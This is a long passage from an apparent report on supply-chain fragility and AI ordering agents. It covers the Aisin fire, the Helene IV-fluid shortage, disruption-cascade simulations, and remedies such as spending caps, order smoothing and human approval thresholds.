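Bray and colleagues include a simple model of what perfectly calculating shops would do. Suppose 73 shops each expect to sell nine more units of a product before it goes out of fashion, and that a lost sale costs as much as an unsold unit. The warehouse will receive no more stock. While it has plenty, each shop keeps a single unit and replaces it after every sale. By the model's formula, when the warehouse is down to 365 units, every shop orders five more at the same moment and the warehouse is empty. (The result requires a sufficiently large number of shops.)

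The real staff ordered only a third more often when stock was low. Some of that restraint may have come from expecting another delivery to the warehouse, which the model rules out. But some probably came from inattention or from different ideas of when stock was worryingly low, and identical agents would lack those differences. In the STOCKTAKE simulation, the importer's agent ordered 80 extra units during a short canal closure, which suggests that language models can overreact to a supply problem even without rivals.

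Speed would matter less in a chain like this one, where shops order and the warehouse reviews orders once a day, than in one where a supplier accepts orders at any hour and serves whoever comes first. A retailer could test the effect of information directly by letting agents order for some of its shops and hiding the warehouse's stock levels from half of those agents.

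## Disruptions at concentrated suppliers and maps of who supplies whom

Hoarding makes a shortage worse, but many shortages begin when a supplier that is hard to replace stops producing. Past disruptions show how far the damage can spread, but they are weaker evidence of whether buyers created this dependence by seeking low prices.

### The fire at Aisin

On 1 February 1997, a fire at a factory of the Japanese parts maker Aisin Seiki destroyed the lines that made proportioning valves, which help prevent skidding by controlling the pressure on a car's rear brakes. The valves cost only 770 to 1,400 yen each (roughly $6 to $12), but nearly every Toyota needed one, and Aisin made them only at this factory.

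Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, interviewed managers at six firms involved less than two months after the fire. They attribute Toyota's reliance on Aisin partly to close ties (Toyota owned about a fifth of the company, which had begun as a Toyota department) and partly to Aisin's record on cost, quality and delivery. In CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire*, a Toyota manager concedes that using one source and holding almost no stock was a calculated risk. Using one source let Aisin produce on a large scale and pass on the savings in lower prices, but Toyota acknowledged that it had not factored in the possibility of a fire.

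Toyota had two or three days' worth of valves. It shut 20 of its 30 assembly lines on Monday and nearly all of them on Tuesday and Wednesday. Two plants reopened on Thursday, and the others reopened on Friday with a single shift. By the next Monday the plants were making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, but they needed another week to reach the planned 15,500. The disruption therefore lasted longer than the usual summary suggests, though it is accurate to say that Toyota reopened after two days.

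The fire reduced Toyota's output by about 70,000 vehicles and its revenue by 160 billion yen. Toyota said it later made up most of the vehicles through overtime and holiday shifts, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen (roughly $160 million to $250 million). Aisin lost another 7.8 billion yen. Japan's trade ministry estimated that the fire cut the February output of the whole transport equipment industry by 8.3%.

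A few more days of stock might have helped. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, Mitsubishi had about two days' worth of Aisin's valves and had to close some lines. Suzuki had three or four days' worth, Isuzu had five, and neither had to stop. Suzuki and Isuzu could also switch production to models that didn't use the valve, so the extra stock may not be the only reason they kept running.

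Aisin made 32,500 valves a day for all its customers. Ten days' output would have been worth 250 to 455 million yen. At an assumed holding cost of 10% a year, keeping that much in stock would have cost at most 46 million yen a year. The fire caused a loss of 20 billion yen, so the stock would have paid for itself even if such a fire happened only once in 400 years. An agent that minimised cost and had a realistic estimate of the fire risk might therefore have held more stock than Toyota's managers did.

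However, the true risk of a serious fire may have been lower than 1 in 400 a year. If Toyota had depended on 100 factories in the same way, each with that level of risk, it would have had a shutdown like this about every four years. Nishiguchi and Beaudet describe the fire as one of the worst crises in the company's history, which suggests that such shutdowns were rarer than that.

### Why Toyota recovered quickly

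Aisin began faxing its design drawings to other firms on Sunday. Between 60 and 70 firms made valves, and about 150 others helped indirectly, for example by finding machine tools. Nishiguchi and Beaudet's total of more than 200 firms therefore includes both groups.

Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, had a prototype ready on Monday and was producing in volume on Tuesday. Denso, Toyota's largest supplier, set aside about 40 general-purpose machines and began making 1,600 valves a day on Wednesday evening. Another supplier passed the work to three small workshops, one with six employees. Brother, a sewing machine maker that had never produced a car part, also joined in. When Toyota returned to its planned output, Aisin was making less than 10% of the valves.

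Firms started work without agreeing on payment. Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, and Toyota gave its direct suppliers a bonus of 1% of their sales to Toyota that quarter. The bonuses totalled more than 15 billion yen.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet credit the recovery to skills the suppliers had built up over years of solving production problems together. They also point out that the help was not entirely voluntary. Many suppliers were losing millions of yen for every day that Toyota stayed closed, and a firm that refused might have lost future business. It also helped that the valve was a mature product with no secret technology. Ordinary machine tools could make it, though slowly, whereas no group of cooperating firms could have improvised a computer chip in three days.

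The help still greatly reduced Toyota's losses. Aisin's damaged machines were not all working again until mid-March. If Toyota had waited six weeks for them, it would have lost production of about 465,000 vehicles at its planned rate of output, instead of 70,000.

Supplier concentration and close ties tend to go together. *Building Resilient Supply Chains* reports that Japanese carmakers have fewer than half as many suppliers for each part as American ones, and that their supplier relationships last 70% longer. Toyota accepted the risk of close ties and reportedly planned to keep buying nearly all its valves from Aisin. In 2022 a cyberattack on a single supplier, Kojima Industries, stopped all 14 of Toyota's Japanese plants, though only for a day, according to Toyota Times' *Deepening Ties in Difficult Times* (2023).

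### Hospital fluids after Hurricane Helene

American hospitals had no comparable group of helpers when they lost their main source of intravenous fluids, the salt or sugar solutions dripped into patients' veins. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's plant at North Cove, North Carolina, which made about 60% of the country's supply. Baxter rationed the fluids according to customers' past purchases, and many hospitals postponed operations that could wait. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) temporarily allowed imports from Baxter's plants abroad. The first production line restarted about five weeks after the storm, and full production took several months.

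In a 2019 report on the causes of drug shortages, the FDA described a buying practice that makes such shortages more likely. Buyers of older generic medicines can compare prices but can't see how reliable each factory is. A maker that spends more on maintenance or spare capacity therefore gets no reward for it, and prices can fall so low that some makers leave the market. When a remaining factory has trouble, the others need new equipment or regulatory approval before they can expand production. Like these buyers, an agent that compares only quotations would miss differences in reliability.

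But low prices may not be why hospitals depended on North Cove. The FDA's analysis covered shortages of many medicines and came five years before the storm. A sterile factory is expensive to build and needs regulatory approval, and bags of salt water are heavy and cheap, so a few very large plants would have an advantage even if hospitals paid more. Higher prices might have kept more competitors in business, but we can't tell how many from one flood.

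### The 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and the nuclear accident at Fukushima that followed, hit thousands of Japanese firms at once, whereas the fire and the flood had each stopped one plant. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects using the records of a credit-reporting agency, which list the suppliers and customers of roughly half of Japan's firms. They compared firms that had trading partners in the disaster area with firms that were further away in the supply network.

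| Firm's connection to the disaster area | Effect on sales growth in the following year, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A supplier there | −3.8 |
| A customer there | −3.1 |
| A supplier whose own supplier was there | −2.8 |
| A customer whose own customer was there | −2.1 |

In a separate comparison, sales growth was 3.3 percentage points lower at firms inside the disaster area than at firms outside the region. The disaster-area firms' customers elsewhere in Japan therefore lost about as much sales growth, although the two estimates use different comparison groups.

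The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Growth there fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues fitted an economic model to the firm data and estimate that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 points in total. When they removed the supply links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the model's estimate fell to 0.21 points, so those links account for more than half of the estimated loss.

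Industrial output in the four prefectures fell by more than 40% at first, but less than a year later, in February 2012, it was only 3.5% lower than before the earthquake. Power shortages also held back production well into the summer, so the national loss is harder to attribute to supply links than the differences between firms are.

The study is strong evidence that damage spreads through supply links, but it doesn't show that firms with fewer suppliers suffered more. The records show who bought from whom, but not how much they bought, why they chose that supplier or whether they had another source for the same part. No single buying practice explains the losses, and no major industry was concentrated in the region. Transport machinery, for example, made up 2.6% of the region's output and 5.8% of the country's.

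The same disaster would probably do more harm in a manufacturing centre. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that a major earthquake in the Tokai region, a hub of Japanese manufacturing, could lower national growth by up to 2.17 percentage points. They put the probability of this at more than 10% over 30 years.

### Inputs that are hard to replace

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) uses 30 years of natural disasters in the United States to help explain why some supply links pass on more damage than others. After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The fall was statistically significant only if the supplier made a specific input, meaning one that is hard to obtain elsewhere. This held whether specificity was measured by a standard classification of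 traded goods, the supplier's research spending, or its number of patents.

The customers' sales did not rebound above their usual level afterwards, so most of the lost sales were never recovered. Suppliers far from the disaster also lost sales if they shared a customer with a supplier it had hit, because a carmaker that can't get brake valves, for example, doesn't need more tyres. In total, each dollar of sales that the suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers.

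These suppliers provided only a small share of what their customers bought, so an agent that looks for risk among the most expensive purchases could miss suppliers like them. The sample consists of listed companies and customers that bought at least 10% of a supplier's output, so the $2.40 estimate may not apply to smaller firms. Barrot and Sauvagnat obtained similar results with another set of supply links, not limited to listed companies.

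### How to compute a cascade

Researchers simulate supplier failures on maps of real supply networks because past disasters can't show what would happen if a particular supplier failed tomorrow. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, built such a map from Ecuador's tax records for 2015, which show the value of sales between 86,385 firms.

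The simulation begins by setting one firm's output to zero. It then calculates how much production each customer loses for lack of inputs, and how much each supplier loses for lack of orders. Those firms pass the losses on, and the calculation repeats until no firm's output changes by more than one percentage point between rounds. The firm's systemic risk is the share of the network's production lost by the end.

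Two assumptions determine how much a customer loses. First, the researchers use a survey of experts to decide which inputs are essential to each industry. If a firm lacks several essential inputs, the worst shortage sets its output, while shortages of non-essential inputs add up. Second, the customer can partly replace a failed supplier, depending on how much of the supplier's industry is still working. For one supplier of an essential input,

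customer's loss = dependence × supplier's loss × effective market share

Dependence here is the share of the input that the customer buys from this supplier. The effective market share is the supplier's normal sales divided by what its industry can still produce, capped at 1.

Suppose a bottler buys all its caps from a firm with 2% of the cap market. The table shows how much production the bottler loses if that firm stops supplying caps, either alone or together with a larger rival.

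| Cap makers that stop | Industry output still available | Bottler's lost production |
|---|---|---|
| The small firm only | 98% | 2% |
| The small firm and a rival with 50% of the market | 48% | 4% |
| The small firm and a rival with 90% | 8% | 25% |
| The small firm and a rival with 97% | 1% | 100% |

The bottler never bought anything from the rival, but it needs the rival as a backup.

The formula also makes larger suppliers harder to replace. If the bottler's only supplier has 30% of the market and fails alone, the bottler loses 43% of its production. If the supplier has half the market, the bottler stops completely. A simulation of this kind can therefore show where concentration would do the most damage, but it can't test whether concentration is dangerous, because that assumption is built into the formula.

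### Joint failures in Ecuador

Fialkowski and colleagues compared the damage when two firms fail together with the sum of the damage when each fails alone. In the most extreme case, the separate failures would reduce Ecuador's production by a total of 0.36%, but the joint failure would reduce it by 94%, about 257 times as much. One firm was a small supplier to a company whose own failure would bring down much of the network. The other was a large firm in the small supplier's industry, like the rival cap maker.

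It is very rare for two firms to do far more damage by failing together than by failing separately. Among two million random pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times the combined damage of their separate failures. On average, failing together added 0.71% to that combined damage. To find the worst combinations, the researchers simulated the failure of large random groups of firms, kept the groups that did unexpectedly heavy damage, and removed firms one at a time until only those essential to the damage remained.

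A company would miss these combinations if it tested its supply chain by removing one supplier at a time or looked only at market share. In Ecuador's seafood network, the joint failure of the largest cargo handler and a much smaller one cut the network's output by 35%, five times the sum of their separate effects. The joint failure of the two largest cargo handlers cut it by only 6.7%. The average of 0.71% is also less reassuring than it looks, because floods, wars and cyberattacks don't hit firms at random and may well disrupt two producers of the same input.

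The size of the losses is much less believable than the pattern. In the simulation, the failure of any one of 64 firms would bring down more than 80% of Ecuador's production. The model leaves out inventories, imports and the price increases that would direct scarce goods to the firms that need them most, and it treats everything an industry sells as one product. Fialkowski and colleagues say the large cascades might take months to unfold in reality, and that their results should then count as an upper limit.

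### Rewiring the network

In *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2025) used the same kind of simulation to ask whether firms could reduce the risk by exchanging suppliers. They studied parts of the Ecuadorian and Hungarian networks with about 1,000 firms each.

Their program picks two supply links between the same pair of industries, such as two bottlers that buy labels from different printers, and swaps the printers. If the two purchases differ in size, it swaps only the matching amount. It then recalculates the average systemic risk of all the firms. It keeps every swap that lowers the risk, and keeps a swap that raises it with probability

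exp(−*β* × increase in risk)

Accepting a few bad swaps helps the program avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement. In the most successful runs, *β* rises over time, so the program accepts bad swaps less and less often. Each firm must still buy the same amount from each industry, and its total sales can't change by more than 20%.

| Network | Change in average risk after selective swaps | Change after random swaps |
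|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks, Ecuador | −50% | +9% |
| Seafood, Ecuador | −42% | +2% |
| Cars, Hungary | −33% | +7% |
| Food, Hungary | −16% | +4% |

The risk fell because of changes in which firms bought from which, not because firms added suppliers. The selective swaps increased the number of links in the soft-drinks network from 9,323 to 13,177, because the program often split purchases, but random swaps added about as many links without reducing the risk. In the two Hungarian networks, the number of links stayed the same.

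If firms' search for low prices had led them to especially dangerous suppliers, the random swaps should have made the networks safer, but the risk stayed roughly the same. However, the swaps could not make a large supplier much smaller, so this test would not detect any risk that cost-cutting had created earlier by letting a few suppliers grow very large.

Zelbi and colleagues did not measure what the swaps would cost. Two printers in the same industry may differ in quality, distance and the labels they can print, so some of the new links might be expensive or impossible. The researchers argue that switching may be fairly cheap, because about 55% of supply links in Hungary disappear within a year. But the links that firms drop easily may not be the ones that would have to change. A buyer also can't tell which swaps are safer, because few countries collect the necessary data and firms don't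 have access to it.

### Which car suppliers are critical

The Ecuadorian and Hungarian simulations treat an industry's products as interchangeable. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) shows how much this kind of assumption affects results. It maps about 77,000 firms and 197,000 supply links in the global car industry, along with the products the firms sell.

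In the simulation, a firm that loses a supplier contacts three possible replacements a week. A replacement can accept new orders only if it has spare capacity, which averages a quarter of its current sales. The firm fails if it has no possible replacements left to contact, or if its stock runs out before one accepts its orders.

The study compared two definitions of a possible replacement. Under the loose definition, any firm that shares at least one product with the failed supplier counts. Robert Bosch Korea, for instance, lists 101 products, so a maker of door modules could replace it as a supplier of engine computers. Under the strict definition, the replacement must sell something similar to the lost product, as judged by software that compares the meanings of product names. The typical lost product had about 31,000 possible replacements under the loose definition and about 830 under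 the strict one.

When a well-connected supplier failed, the strict definition made the cascade four to five times larger. In one typical comparison, an average of 16 other firms failed instead of three. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because only 6% of the links had information on the product sold and the researchers filled in the rest from each supplier's product list. With other ways of filling the gaps, or a different threshold for similarity, the cascade was between 1.2 and 18 times larger.

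To find the critical suppliers, Rolf and colleagues estimated the chance that a failure would pass along each link. About 30% of customers failed after losing the supplier of a product with few substitutes, compared with 4% when the product had many. The customer's size and the share of its purchases that came from the failed supplier made little difference.

They then combined these chances over three steps of the supply chain. If a supplier's failure has a 30% chance of stopping a customer, and that customer's failure has a 20% chance of stopping one of its own customers, then the supplier's failure has a 6% chance of stopping the customer's customer. Each supplier's score is the sum of these chances. The 50 suppliers with the highest scores included 32 of the 50 that did the most damage in the simulation. The top 50 included 20 of them under a similar score that ignored substitutes, and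 18 when suppliers were ranked by number of customers.

The score has a built-in advantage in predicting the simulation's results, because both use the same estimate of substitutes. Only real disruptions could show whether it identifies the right suppliers, and the Aisin fire suggests that it would sometimes be wrong. Most of the firms that replaced Aisin had never made the valve, so a search of product lists would have missed them. The strict definition can also count too many substitutes. Many companies sell chips with the same name as Nexperia's, but a carmaker has to test and approve them before using them.

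The simulation also does not model recovery. In a scenario based on the 2011 earthquake, each of Japan's five main carmakers failed in at least 94% of runs, even when relatively few suppliers closed at the start. Actual Japanese vehicle output in April 2011 was about 80% below its earlier rate, but carmakers began to resume production in the middle of that month. A large stock of parts would not have helped much in the simulation, because a firm fails as soon as it has no suppliers left to ask, even if it still has parts.

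### What this means for procurement agents

None of these studies included a procurement agent. They give good reason to worry about supplier concentration when an input is hard to replace, whether people or agents do the buying. The claim that agents would increase concentration rests on other evidence, mainly the theory of why private buyers protect themselves too little and the simulated markets in which agents crowded onto the same suppliers. Tax records like Ecuador's could help test this claim by showing suppliers' market shares before and after companies adopted agents.

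The history of these suppliers also suggests that agents would sometimes change little. Human buyers had already made Toyota dependent on Aisin and hospitals dependent on North Cove. Both suppliers benefited from large-scale production, so a cost-minimising agent would probably have chosen them too.

So far, companies seem to use agents mostly to buy things that are fairly easy to replace, such as Walmart's shopping carts and fleet services. If Barrot and Sauvagnat are right, relying on one supplier for these should do limited damage. But an input stays easy to replace only while other firms still supply it, and suppliers that keep losing orders may close.

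## Objectives and limits for agents that place orders

A company that lets an agent place orders can change the agent's objective, how much it may order, what information it receives, and when it needs a person's approval. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from the Beer Game and similar simulations, although at least one large British grocer adopted order smoothing in the early 2000s.

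### Retraining one model for every stage

Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen-3 4B, the cheapest model in their 25-week games. The model played batches of simulated games, placing the orders for all four firms. For each firm and week, the training program added up the costs that followed and compared them with the average for the same firm and week across the batch. It then made the model more likely to repeat orders that led to below-average costs. Customer demand in training varied randomly around averages of 5 to 20 cases a week.

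Four copies of the retrained model then played the standard game 30 times, each seeing only its own firm's situation.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $1,585 | $952 |
| Cost of the worst run | $2,847 | $1,353 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 13% |

The largest order in any run stayed below 100 cases, though that is a loose limit when customers never buy more than eight.

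Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs. The supply chain then cost more to run than with the untrained model, and extreme orders still occurred.

Long and colleagues credit system-wide feedback, but their results do not show that agents must aim to minimise the whole chain's costs. Of the four ways they tried of scoring the shared model, the best judged each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. The separately trained models also learned from their own firms' costs. The shared model differed from them in learning from the experience of all four firms.

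Pooling may help because training a model in the factory role exposes it to the effects of erratic orders from downstream. It may also help because the shared model learns from four times as many decisions, or because a separately trained model has to adapt to three partners that are changing at the same time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Firms in a supply chain might therefore get steadier orders without agreeing on a common objective, if one model can learn from all of them. A software vendor with customers at several stages could arrange this. But the same model would then place orders at every stage, so any fault in it would appear at all of them at once.

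Even after retraining, the model's costs could still be about 50% higher than those of a simple ordering rule, if such a rule beats these students by as much as it beat Sterman's players.

### Letting a formula set the quantity

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining a language model with a standard ordering formula. They used 1,320 ordering problems, some based on sales at the fashion retailer H&M. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A score of 1 would mean the seller met all demand and never had stock left over.

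| Who decides | All problems | Problems with lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Formula proposes, model sets the order | 0.538 | 0.385 |

In the last column, delivery times varied and each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula kept counting lost goods as on their way, so it ordered too little. When every delivery arrived on schedule, it worked best to have the model forecast and the formula set the order. A company might therefore leave routine orders to the formula and let the model make the final decision only when deliveries go missing.

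The formula also responds better to a change of objective. Baek and colleagues varied the profit on each sale from 1 to 19 times the cost of holding a unit for one period. A seller should hold much more stock when the profit is higher. The formula's orders left unsold stock in 47% of periods at the lowest profit and 60% at the highest, while the model's own orders did so in 74% and 76%. Newer models may do better, but a company that raises the shortage penalty in a language model's instructions shouldn't assume that the agent will hold noticeably more stock.

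### Spending caps

The simplest remedy is to limit what the agent can spend. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. With the untrained Qwen-3 4B, this cut the average cost by 22%, the cost of the worst run by 45%, and the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. The cap made the agent about as consistent as retraining did, and it didn't require access to the model's inner workings, which the makers of many leading models don't allow. Adding a cap to the retrained model helped little.

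A cap works because the costliest mistakes are panic orders. If an agent runs out of stock and tries to order ten weeks' supply, the cap prevents it, so its supplier never sees the surge. A cap also limits shortage gaming. In the earlier example, two carmakers need 100 chips each but order 600 each when a shortage seems very likely. With a cap of 200, each would still get 75 chips in a shortage, but would have 100 too many instead of 500 if supply turned out to be plentiful. At a lower risk of shortage, each orders only 150, so the cap would make no difference.

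The danger of capping orders is that a justified order can look the same as a panic order. Suppose a shop sells 100 packs a week, aims to hold four weeks' sales in stock and may order at most 200 packs a week. Sales then rise permanently to 180 a week. The shop now needs 180 packs a week to replace what it sells, plus another 320 in total to reach its new target of 720. The cap leaves room for only 20 extra packs a week, so closing the gap takes 16 weeks, and the shop would be short of stock for most of that time. If sales rose to 200 a week or more, it would never catch up.

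A cap that moves with sales avoids much of this. If the cap were twice the latest week's sales, the shop could order 360 packs in the first week and 320 in the second, which would close the gap. A wholesaler or factory would have to base its cap on sales to final customers, because the orders it receives may already be inflated.

Even an order cap that moves with sales slows preparation for a disruption. A buyer that learns its supplier will close for eight weeks needs to build up eight weeks' extra supply while its sales, and therefore its cap, are still normal. If the cap is twice normal sales, the buyer can add only one extra week's supply per week, so it needs eight weeks' warning.

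Long and colleagues knew total customer demand for the whole game when they set the cap, an advantage a company would lack. They warn that a loose cap gives little protection and a tight one stops the agent from responding to real changes.

### Closing only part of the gap

An order-up-to rule makes up any shortfall in stock at once. A smoothing rule makes up only part of it each period:

order = expected demand + (1/*T*) × gap

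The gap is how far the stock position has fallen below its level in an average week. With *T* = 1, this is the order-up-to rule. With *T* = 4, the agent makes up a quarter of the remaining gap each week. Suppose the shop that normally sells 100 packs sells 180 one week. Under an order-up-to rule with a fixed target, the agent orders 80 extra packs straight away. Under the smoothing rule with *T* = 4, it orders 20 extra, then 15, then 11, and so on.

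If demand in different weeks is independent and the agent knows its average, two formulas describe the trade-off:

order variance = demand variance ÷ (2*T* − 1)

rise in stock variance = demand variance × (*T* − 1)² ÷ (2*T* − 1)

With *T* = 4, order variance falls to 1/7 (about 0.14) of demand variance, and stock variance rises by 9/7 (about 1.29) of demand variance.

Two control-theory papers give the same results in different notation. Disney, Maltz and colleagues (2015), in *The safety stock and inventory cost paradox*, write the ratio of order variance to demand variance as *β*/(2 − *β*), where *β* is the share of the gap that the rule closes each period. When *β* is a quarter, the ratio is 0.14, whatever the lead time. Chen and Disney (2007), in *The Myopic Order-Up-To Policy with a Proportional Feedback Controller*, use a rule that closes 1/*T* of the gap each period. They find that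 with a lead time of one period, the variance of stock is *T*²/(2*T* − 1) times the variance of the forecast error, which equals the variance of demand when demand is independent. The multiplier is 1 for *T* = 1 and about 2.29 for *T* = 4.

The extra stock can be cheap when the lead time is long. The firm in the earlier safety-stock example had a four-week lead time and held about 13,000 units; with *T* = 4 it would need about 15,000. At $1 per unit, the extra stock costs around $2,000 a year, on purchases of $10 million. In return, the standard deviation of the supplier's weekly orders falls from 4,000 units to about 1,500.

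Who pays for the stock matters more than how much it costs. In an example by Chen and Disney, a manufacturer makes an average of five units per period. The first six units in a period cost $100 each, and any more cost $200 each because of overtime. With independent demand, the cheapest value of *T* is about 1.76. Based on their figures, this value cuts extra spending on overtime from $8.33 a period to about $1.51 and raises stock and backlog costs from $14.99 to about $16.61. The manufacturer pays for both, so it saves about $5.20 a period.

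Now suppose a buyer holds the stock and a supplier pays for the overtime. Smoothing costs the buyer $1.62 a period and saves the supplier $6.82. An agent that minimises the buyer's costs will not smooth its orders, even though the two firms together would gain. A 0.4% discount on the $500 of goods would save the buyer $2, which is more than smoothing costs it, and so change the agent's decision. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) also cites earlier work in which smoothing lowered the cost of the whole system but raised the retailer's stock costs.

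Buyers sometimes gain from smoothing their orders even without a discount. Disney and colleagues examine long shipping routes on which a later order can overtake an earlier one. For most service targets in their example, the buyer's costs are lowest when it closes roughly three-quarters of the gap. This saves the buyer only a little, but it reduces the variance of its orders by about 40%.

Chen and Disney report that order-up-to rules controlled at least 60% of sales value at two of the four largest British grocers. One of these grocers added smoothing to its ordering software in a 2001 trial and then extended it across its British business. Disney and colleagues say that Tesco and the printer maker Lexmark have used the rule.

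One of the main weaknesses of smoothing is that the formulas assume the agent knows average demand, whereas a real agent has to estimate it. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) reports that an order-up-to rule with moving-average or exponential-smoothing forecasts amplifies swings for every demand pattern and lead time. A smoothing rule reduces this effect, but a company may also have to make the forecasts respond more slowly.

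Second, stock recovers slowly after an interruption, a drawback that Arief also notes. With *T* = 4, about a quarter of the gap remains after five weekly orders. The slow recovery protects a newly reopened supplier from a surge of orders, but leaves the buyer exposed if another interruption soon follows. A company could use a large *T* in normal times and let a person lower it after a disruption.

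### What the agent knows

In theory, telling every stage of the supply chain what customers are buying reduces order swings but doesn't eliminate them. Long and colleagues tested this in 20-week games by adding a coordinating agent that could see the whole chain and passed on selected information but placed no orders. The table compares average costs when agents also received the current week's customer demand, a spending cap, or both.

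| Model | No remedy | Customer demand | Spending cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |

Sharing demand information cut costs by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for the Qwen model. With GPT-5 mini, it saved almost nothing more once the agents had a cap, perhaps because both measures prevented the same overreactions.

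The cap saved the Qwen model only 3% here, compared with 22% in the 25-week games. Orders drift further apart as a game goes on, so a short trial can understate the value of a limit. (The text and the results table of the paper name different Qwen versions for the 20-week games, which may also explain some of the gap.)

When the agents also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's costs fell to $2,171, 69% lower than with no sharing and about a third lower than the average student team's. But the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's demand alone.

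Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted the agents. The demand pattern may be partly responsible. For a few weeks after the game's single jump in demand, a five-week history includes both the old and new levels, so demand looks volatile even though it has settled. An agent that responds to this apparent volatility may build up stock it doesn't need. Baek and colleagues also found that language models sometimes mistake random variation in demand for a shift. If this is the reason, a longer history might still help a company whose demand really keeps changing, so the company would have to test it on its own sales.

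Buyers can also tell suppliers what they plan to order. *Revisiting Rescheduling MRP Nervousness and the Bullwhip Effect* finds that retailers who smooth their orders, and allow for the smoothing in the forecasts they share, can reduce order swings, the chain's stock costs and the manufacturer's need to reschedule production. A smoothing rule makes orders easy to forecast. After an order for 20 extra packs, the supplier can expect orders for 15 and then 11 extra, apart from the effect of new sales. A language model that gives different orders in the same situation can't forecast its orders as reliably.

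Buyers should not necessarily see everything. At the Chinese supermarket chain, staff hoarded because they could see that the warehouse was running low.

### Human approval

Baek and colleagues provide the best evidence that people catch an ordering agent's mistakes. In a classroom experiment with preregistered hypotheses, 69 participants managed stocks of up to three products with different kinds of help.

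| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's proposal | 0.466 |
| Agent alone | 0.482 |
| Agent, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the agent's proposal and reasons | 0.534 |

People with the final say on every order did better than the agent alone. They reacted to sudden changes in demand and allowed for fashion seasons. Some orders for one product never arrived, and people often ordered more of it than the agent proposed because the agent had not detected the loss. Depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the agent than either they or the agent would have done alone.

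Occasional guidance brought no such gain, which is discouraging for companies that want a person to supervise from a distance. Baek and colleagues note that better models or more frequent guidance could change this result. They also cite a review of many experiments in which teams of people and AI often did no better than the stronger of the two working alone.

Managers in real shops don't always use their discretion to correct mistakes. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* finds that store managers consistently changed the software's proposals, based on 19,417 combinations of product and shop in one supermarket chain. Their incentives may have differed from the software's objective, or they may have thought its proposals were wrong. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes managers who kept postponing orders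 that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. These changes in timing add delay and variation to orders that the software might have placed steadily.

A company can limit these problems by asking for approval only when an order is unusually large or small. Baek and colleagues cite a study of forecasts at four companies that supports this approach. Small human adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them.

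A threshold also keeps the workload manageable, at least in normal times. Suppose a company buys 10,000 parts every week, and the standard deviation of orders for each part is a fifth of the average. If a person has to approve any order more than 50% above average, about 62 orders a week will need approval. Lowering the threshold to 40% raises that to about 230. These figures assume that orders for different parts vary independently. In a general shortage, thousands of orders could cross the threshold in the same week, leaving reviewers the least time to consider each one when delays would do the most harm.

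Delaying orders for approval does harm even without a crisis. If every order waited a week for approval, a four-week lead time would become five weeks. Safety stock would have to rise by about 12%, and if the agent forecast demand with an eight-week moving average, the lower bound on order variance would rise from 2.5 to about 3 times the variance of demand. Requiring approval only for orders above a threshold limits the delay to a few orders. The company can reduce the harm further by ordering the normal quantity at once and holding only the excess for approval.

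However, some serious mistakes would never reach a reviewer. If a shipment is lost and the agent still counts it as on its way, the next order can look normal. An alert for overdue deliveries would catch this, but a limit on order size might not. Reviewers can also have the same bad incentives as the agent. The Chinese supermarket's staff placed the extra orders themselves, so they would presumably have approved them.

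In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) ran 240 ten-week Beer Games and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged an agent to consult a person. Greater independence was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect on the other two firms. But the simulated person approved every request, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers catch errors. No study described here directly tests an approval threshold. Baek and colleagues' participants looked at every order for one product at a time, which is far more attention than a company can give each of thousands of parts.

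### The remedies compared

These remedies mainly limit swings in orders, and none reduces dependence on a single supplier. A cap and a smoothing rule look like the best starting point because a company can build both into its ordering software, where the agent can't ignore them.

| Remedy | Route to fragility it addresses | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain one model on all stages | Order swings, including those from the agent's inconsistency | Average cost down 40% and worst run down 52% in the Beer Game | Needs access to the model and data from several stages; puts the same model everywhere |
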